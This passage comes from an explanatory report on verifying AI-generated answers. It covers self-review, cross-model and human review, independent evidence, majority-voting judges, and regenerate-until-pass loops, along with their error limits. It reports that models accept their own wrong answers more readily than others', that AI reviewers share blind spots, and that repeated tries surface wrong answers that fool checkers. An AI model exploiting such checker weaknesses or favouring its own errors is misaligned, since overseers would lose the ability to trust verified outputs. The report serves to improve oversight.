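Both rules discard information if the checks produce suspicion scores. When the scores are combined, a strong suspicion from one check and a mild one from the other can count for more than two mild ones. In Gan and Gan's Gaussian model from the fifth section, a user could detect 96% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 9.75% by combining the scores of two independent checks. Letting either check flag an output detects 91% at the same rate.

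### Asking the same model again

The easiest second check to add is often another review by the model that wrote the answer. Jin and colleagues tested whether models are especially bad at catching their own errors. They collected six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images, then had each model judge all of the answers with their authorship hidden.

All six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than the others' wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how hard each model's errors were to catch, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the model's own. At those odds, a model that catches half of other models' errors would catch about 10% to 30% of its own.

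Even when a model couldn't see its earlier wrong answer, its new answer to the same question repeated the error, or was compatible with it, 79% of the time. Agreement between two attempts by the same model is therefore weak evidence that either is correct. These were small open models working on medical images, so the rates may not apply to larger models or other tasks.

A different method helped more, even with the same model. The researchers' procedure, MirageCheck, rechecks answers that have passed an ordinary check. The model answers the question again and turns the difference between its two answers into a narrow question about the image, such as which side of the body a finding is on. In a new session, it answers the narrow question without seeing either earlier answer. The first answer passes only if the answer to the narrow question supports it.

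The study's averages imply that MirageCheck flagged about 46% of the wrong answers that had passed and about 26% of the correct ones. With these rates, the second check in the running example would be worth running only if it took less than about 1.2 minutes per answer. It would be worth more on the study's questions, because the models initially got more than half of them wrong.

### Asking a different model

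*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6, including program modules, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each item had five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude itself in a new session, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors. Adding a second Claude review brought the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review brought it to 85. The second Claude review caught only 9% of the errors the first had missed, and GPT-5.4 caught 31%. Even the mixed pair found fewer errors than the 96 or so that two independent reviewers with the same individual detection rates would have found. A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, added only two more.

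But GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude, because 20 of its 30 reviews in that run were in English, while the material was in Korean and an automatic program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by keyword.

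The study gives limited evidence about false alarms. Across all the reviews it tallied, 374 of Claude's 1,480 findings (25%) matched a planted error, as did 771 of the other models' 2,759 (28%). Song counted the rest as false, but some probably pointed to real errors that nobody had planted. A second model can also add false alarms of its own. Other developers' models sometimes wrongly flagged real features or tools connected with Claude as nonexistent.

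Song reanalyzed a second set of data, published verdicts on 900 responses from older models, 649 of which were wrong. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised the share of errors detected by only half a percentage point, which could be chance. Where the mixed pair did detect more errors, it also raised more false alarms. Some of the benefit of a second model may therefore come from the combined check being stricter, and a user could make a check stricter without another model.

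### Pooling many reviewers

Enough different reviewers can together catch most errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and compared eleven AI review systems. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91, and adding two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model again found no further errors.

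The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Without those statements, a reader can't tell whether the researchers selected favorable results, but no system flagged that they were missing. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so seven shared misses out of 100 clearly suggest that the systems have a weakness in common.

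A reviewer's overall detection rate is a poor guide to how much it adds as a second check. The commercial tool Refine.ink caught 57 errors, fewer than several general-purpose models, but it caught more of the errors that the best model missed than any other system did. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which makes the value of pooling hard to judge. The best system left 512 comments on the ten papers, and all eleven left 3,641. Someone reading them all would go through about 140 extra comments for each of the 22 extra errors, though many comments presumably repeated one another. The detection rates also depend on how Litvak chose the errors. The models caught the first set too easily, so Litvak replaced it with a harder one.

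Panels of model judges show the same overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges carried only as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten other judges carried as much as 3.5.

#### People and models notice different things

A person may add more than another model by noticing different kinds of problems. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied reviews of instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a software project. A program's tests can't show whether a rule in such a file is true or necessary, so a reviewer has to judge it.

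About 25% of people's comments were about missing information, compared with 5% of AI reviewers' comments. Formatting and structure made up 19% of AI comments and 3% of people's. These are shares of comments, not detection rates. But in 109 of the 139 cases where people and AI both reviewed a change that included an AI-written file, people raised at least one substantive concern that the AI had missed.

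Yang and colleagues then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and the full project, and counted how many of 1,912 human concerns each one raised. Individually they raised 25, 62 and 75, and together they raised 132, or 6.9%. Only three concerns appeared in all three reviews, so a rule requiring all three to agree would have missed nearly all the human concerns.

This test measures how closely AI reviewers resemble people, not how many problems they find. AI reviewers get no credit for valid concerns that people overlooked, and some human concerns were matters of preference. But where the outcome was recorded, the change's author had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed.

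### Different evidence or a different method

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, separated the effect of using another model from that of using other evidence. In their simulation, AI agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing who had access to a system. An action was unsafe if, for example, someone had revoked its approval but the agent's data was out of date. A small language model checked each proposal against a second feed of the same data. The researchers then added a second check that used a different model, a different data source or both, and let either check block the action.

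| Second check | Unsafe proposals caught by the pair | False-alarm rate of the second check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same data source | 26% | 13% |
| Different model, same data source | 37% | 31% |
| Same model, independent data source | 67% | 27% |
| Different model, independent data source | 77% | 63% |

Changing the data source raised detection by 41 percentage points, and changing the model raised it by 11. The different model also produced many more false alarms. Because either check could block an action, the pair's false-alarm rate was at least as high as the rate in the last column. An independent source with the same model seems the best choice here unless unsafe actions are extremely harmful.

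The size of the effect depends on the faults that Zheng and colleagues built into the simulation, many of which affected the shared data. When every source was out of date, even the pair with a different model and an independent source approved 41% of unsafe proposals. The advantage also disappeared in a test with questions about financial reports, where neither model could interpret the evidence well enough to benefit from better data. One model rejected every answer, and the other accepted 17% of wrong answers when it saw the corrupted data and 20% when it saw the correct data.

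Two checks can also look different and still share the assumption that causes the error. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two catalogues of objects in orbit. One program counted inconsistencies directly from the source files, and another queried a database built from those files. They agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. The worst error was in the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other listed as no longer in orbit. Both programs gave 932, but the corrected figure is 220.

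Both programs had imported the same definitions, which treated an object as still in orbit unless its status code was on a list of codes for objects that were gone. One catalogue's record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft ended when the spacecraft docked with another vehicle, while the other catalogue recorded its landing. The programs counted this as a contradiction, although both records were right. Reading the catalogue's documentation exposed most of the error, but the first corrected count, 261, was still too high. Checking each object's history in a file the project had never used brought the count down to 220.

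Asking for independence didn't produce it either. Rovai showed three Claude models the faulty program and asked them to write another way to compute the count, sometimes telling them to make it independent or forbidding shared code. Of 75 attempts, 72 returned the wrong count, 932. When the request included the catalogue's own definitions, 29 of 30 attempts still gave that number. The test covered one task and models from one company, and the models couldn't look anything up. But Rovai also recounts software research from the 1980s, which found that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

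A test based on a written rule can catch an error that every reviewer misses. Zietsman (2026) asked four AI reviewers to find a bug in a function that checked medical diagnosis codes. The function broke a published rule about which codes can be the main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed the bug in all five of their attempts, but a test that encoded the rule caught it. Zietsman wrote the tests knowing where the bugs were, so the experiment can't show how often such tests would succeed in practice. More reviews of the code alone may not help in a case like this, because the missing information was in the diagnosis coding rules.

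Another model can sometimes supply such information. In the same experiment, Claude insisted that a function with the wrong fuel reserves for jets and piston aircraft was correct, while Gemini found the error every time. But a user can't count on another model knowing the relevant rule, and can get it directly by looking it up. If the first check was a careful reading, looking for new evidence is usually better than asking for another opinion.

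The most direct way to choose a second check is to audit some of the answers that passed the first, then run each candidate on them and count the errors it catches and the correct answers it flags.

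## Regenerating answers until one passes

An AI can replace its own flagged answers instead of leaving them to a person. When an automatic check flags an answer, the AI discards it and writes a new one, repeating this until an answer passes or it reaches a fixed number of tries. Researchers call this resampling or rejection sampling. It suits programming especially well because running tests takes none of the user's time.

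More tries make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they don't make a passed answer more trustworthy.

### The chance of ending with a correct answer

For a single task, let q be the chance that any one try is wrong. The chance that a try is correct and passes is

a = (1 − q)(1 − f)

and the chance that it passes at all, correct or not, is

s = a + q(1 − d)

The loop reaches try number k only if the check flagged all k − 1 tries before it, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ if the tries are independent. The chance of ending with a correct answer on try k is therefore a(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding this up over N tries gives

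a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The factor in brackets is the chance that an answer passes within N tries, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the chance that a passed answer is correct, or one minus the residual error rate, and it doesn't depend on N. So the chance of success can't exceed a/s, however many tries the user allows.

The table shows two tasks that use the check from the running example. On the easy task 10% of tries are wrong, and on the hard task 90% are.

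| Tries allowed | Easy: ends correct | Easy: ends wrong | Hard: ends correct | Hard: ends wrong | Hard: nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 27.0% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 3.3% | 15.5% | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 3.4% | 23.3% | 66.3% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 3.4% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 1.1% |
| No limit | 96.6% | 3.4% | 26.0% | 74.0% | 0% |

On the hard task, ten tries almost always produce an answer that passes, but about three in four of those answers are wrong.

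The loop takes 1/s tries on average, which is 1.1 for the easy task and 2.7 for the hard one. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive this number and show that the benefit of the loop depends on d − f, Peirce's measure of skill. With unlimited tries, the gain over using the first answer unchecked is

a/s − (1 − q) = q(1 − q)(d − f)/s

For a checker that flags at random, d equals f, so the gain is zero however long the loop runs.

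The detection rate can also differ between tasks. An AI that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake on every try, and the check may be unable to detect it. If this happened on the hard task, the detection rate would be zero and the limit would fall to 9.5%. That is slightly worse than using the first answer unchecked, because the check still discards some correct answers.

### Why late passes mean less

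Users often don't know which tasks are hard for the AI. Suppose a batch contains 900 tasks like the easy one and 100 like the hard one. The AI keeps trying each task until an answer passes:

| Try | Tasks still open | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 779 | 54 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 167 | 94.5 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| 3 | 52 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 44.5% |
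| 4 | 27 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 65.9% |
| 5 | 16 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 72.4% |

The check is equally good on every try, but easy tasks tend to pass early, so later tries are mostly on hard ones. A pass on the fourth try is therefore more likely to be wrong than right. If the loop allows five tries, 9.8% of passed answers are wrong, compared with 6.5% if it stops after one. A user who sees only the final answer should ask how many tries it took.

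Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed 128 math problems on which a 2024 model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was right in 27% of its tries. If the problems had all been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never got 44 of the problems right.

Developers also use this loop to collect training examples for new models. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that with many tries, more solutions to very hard problems end up in the training data, and these are the problems on which a passing solution is most likely to be wrong.

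### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit for programs that language models wrote. They used the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the check, and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the answer key. Each model wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. They removed tasks on which a program failed the original tests but passed the added ones, so the check raised no false alarms.

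The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Several models couldn't match a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because GPT-4o's unchecked programs were correct more often than the weaker models' passing ones. One wrong program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests used only whole numbers.

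Tasks with poor tests caused most of this effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, less than 90% of the programs that passed were correct. Better tests would have raised the limit for every model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date.

Iyengar's analysis of the same HumanEval data seems to show the opposite. The original tests missed only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Both results can be true because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. If the weak model were wrong 90% of the time and the strong one 10%, then at these miss rates 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's.

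A stronger model's mistakes are therefore harder for a fixed set of tests to catch, and a user who switches models should measure the check again. If the checker gives a score, adjusting the cut-off may be enough to correct for this. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare the wrong answers of a larger and a smaller Llama model on math problems. With a fixed cut-off, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the scoring models. After Iyengar reset each cut-off so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine.

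### Choosing the number of tries

There is a best number of tries because each flag makes it more likely that the task is hard. If the user already knew how hard the task was, a flag would add no new information about it, and trying again would be worthwhile either every time or never.

In the running example, a passed answer is worth using only if its chance of being wrong is below 10%. In the mixed batch, that chance is 6.5% on the first try and 17.6% on the second. The user should therefore do the task by hand after a single flag, even if further tries and checks take no time, because a second answer would be too likely to be wrong even if it passed.

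With an automatic check that takes none of the user's time, this policy takes 7.1 minutes per task, including the time lost to errors the check misses. Letting the AI continue until an answer passes takes 10.4 minutes, slightly longer than doing every task by hand.

Stroebl and colleagues studied a user with no such fallback, who gets nothing if no program passes. They gave each correct program that passed a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of between 0 and 8, with no penalty for the tries themselves. Another try is then worthwhile if the expected number of correct passes for each wrong one is higher than the penalty. In the mixed batch, the first try produces about 14 correct passes for each wrong one, the second 4.7 and the third 1.2. With a penalty of 4, the user should allow two tries.

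In their experiment, at the same ratio of four, the best number of tries was at most five for all four models shown, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At high enough ratios it was zero, so the user shouldn't use the model at all.

They also built a simple model of easy and hard tasks, using figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. Llama solves them on 87% of tries, and hard ones on 13%. The tests pass 25% of wrong programs. With these figures, the ratio of correct to wrong programs among those that pass is 5.1 on the first try, 1.4 on the second and 0.7 on the third. Allowing two tries is therefore best if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and allowing none is best if it does ten times as much harm.

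The best number of tries varied a lot between models. For the Code Llama models, the share of passing answers that were wrong rose much more slowly with the number of tries, so more tries were worthwhile when errors did little harm. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also had no data on the ratio in real software projects, so a user has to estimate it.

### How strict the check should be

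A false alarm wastes 10 minutes when a person handles flags but only causes another try in an automatic loop, so the loop's check can be much stricter. The table applies the curve of operating points from the fourth section to the hard task and adds an extremely strict setting.

| Strictness | d | f | Limit on the hard task | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 70.0% | 5.0% | 26% | 2.7 |
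| Strict | 86.1% | 13.9% | 41% | 4.7 |
| Very strict | 95.6% | 32.2% | 63% | 9.3 |
| Extremely strict | 99.97% | 90.0% | 98% | 98 |

The last setting flags nine in ten correct answers, so it would be useless for a person. But in a loop that can retry as often as needed, it raises the limit on the hard task from 26% to 98%.

Real checkers may not allow this. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given question, the loop's accuracy depends only on how often the AI is right and on the checker's ROC curve. With a very large number of tries, only the strict end of the curve matters. If correct answers there are m times as likely to pass as wrong ones, the limit is

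m(1 − q) / (m(1 − q) + q)

If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the user can set the cut-off so that only correct answers pass, and the limit is 100%. In the table, m grows without bound as the check gets stricter, because the curve assumes normally distributed scores. But if a fifth of the wrong answers look exactly like correct ones to the checker, m can't exceed 5, and the limit on the hard task is 36% however strict the check is.

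This also makes it risky to use results from a few tries to predict results from many. A user who wants an answer in one or two tries needs a lenient check, so early results show the lenient end of the curve and almost nothing about the strict end. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same early results are usually compatible with both no further improvement and eventual perfect accuracy.

Their experiments agree with the theory. For a small set of math questions, they had models write 1,000 answers each, estimated the checkers' ROC curves, and closely predicted the loop's accuracy. On all of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a small and a large checking model gave the same accuracy when the loop used few tries, but clearly different accuracy when it used more.

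#### Picking the best of several answers

A common alternative, best-of-N, generates N answers and uses the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues show that regenerating until one passes is at least as accurate for the same average number of answers, as long as the ROC curve has its usual concave shape. The accuracy of both methods approaches the same level as the number of answers grows. But best-of-N can generate all its answers at once, and the user knows in advance how many there will be.

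Best-of-N can also get worse with more answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), an early study of the method, found that accuracy improved up to 400 answers per problem and then fell. The paper suggests that a longer search finds more wrong solutions that fool the checker. According to Dorner and colleagues, accuracy can fall this way only if the ROC curve departs from its usual shape, as it does when the highest-scoring answers are correct less often than those just below them. With a pass-or-flag check of fixed strictness, more tries can't lower the chance of ending with a correct answer, but they raise the chance of ending with a wrong one.

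The check should therefore be stricter when more tries are available. Iyengar tested this with an AI agent that fixed bugs in real software and a model that scored its fixes. With one try, the agent solved 32.5% of the problems. Discarding every fix that scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes were correct and nothing replaced them. The best policy was to use no check for one try, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. These figures count a discarded fix as a failure, so a person who would investigate flagged fixes could still benefit from the check with one try.

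### When judges vote

Another way to change the check is to ask several model judges and follow the majority, which can raise or lower the limit. According to Iyengar, a vote lowers the limit exactly when it multiplies the share of wrong answers that pass by more than it multiplies the share of correct answers that pass.

Iyengar tested the condition with eight model judges and answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, replacing one randomly chosen verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 50.7% to 53.4%, a relative increase of 5.2%. The share of correct answers that passed rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a relative increase of 2.6%. The vote lowered the limit on 61% of the problems, though the average limit stayed at about 72%.

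The vote failed because the judges missed many of the same errors. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. A single judge might still flag one of these answers, but a majority almost never will.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote let through a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. The average limit rose from 57% to 64%. With 64 tries, the loop's success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. A forecast based on the judges' average rates had predicted a rise of 10 points, which was too high because it didn't account for how much their accuracy varied with question difficulty. Someone estimating the value of a vote should measure the rates separately on easy and hard tasks.

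Extra verdicts may also make results worse in practice. *Mid-Harness* (2026) had a model compare possible actions for an agent working in a computer terminal. Asking for five verdicts per comparison instead of one lowered the agent's success rate from 57.1% to 53.4% and made the checking model write about five times as much text. The test had only 98 tasks, so the drop could be due to chance, but the extra verdicts showed no sign of helping.

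### What a few retries can gain

Retries can still be worthwhile, because a good check can bring large gains long before the loop approaches the limit. Iyengar proves that with N tries, the loop's success rate is at most Nq(1 − d) lower than it would be with a check that missed nothing.

Suppose a set of tests catches 99% of wrong programs and raises no false alarms. On the hard task, a single try succeeds 10% of the time. Ten tries raise the chance of success to 63% with these tests and 65% with a perfect check. The difference becomes important only with many more tries. After 100, the chance of success has levelled off at 92% with the tests, while success is almost certain with a perfect check.

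Lu and colleagues tested imperfect checkers in 144 pairs of an answering model and a checking model, with up to ten tries per problem. They used a single round of checking to predict each pair's improvement, which they calculated as the share of passed answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct, the gain a/s − (1 − q) from above. The prediction tracked the actual improvement, more closely with ten tries than with three. A user can therefore estimate how much the loop would improve accuracy without running it, though the estimate assumes unlimited tries and is an average over tasks.

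The gains were largest when the two models came from different families. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, possibly because they already check their work while writing it. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. Retries helped more on math and logic problems than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

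Regenerating answers that a weak check flags may help very little on difficult questions. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model that answered 27.8% of 1,319 questions correctly. Replacing every flagged answer with one new attempt raised the number of correct answers by only eight. Some retries fixed wrong answers, but others replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

#### Nearly perfect checks

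If a check never passes a wrong answer and can pass some correct ones, the chance of ending with a correct answer approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. False alarms, in which the check rejects a correct answer, only increase the number of tries needed. This is why an AI can usefully make thousands of attempts at a proof when Lean checks each one, provided that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

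For very hard tasks, a check has to catch almost every wrong answer for its passes to be reliable. Suppose one try in 1,000 is correct and the check rejects 5% of correct answers. If it also passes 0.1% of wrong answers, about half the answers it passes will be wrong. For 95% of passed answers to be correct, it can pass no more than about one in 20,000 wrong answers.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated tries, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct attempt GSM8K problems 10,000 times each. At least one of its answers matched the key on every problem except one, and the key's answer to that problem was wrong. If thousands of tries all fail, the user should inspect the check before paying for more.
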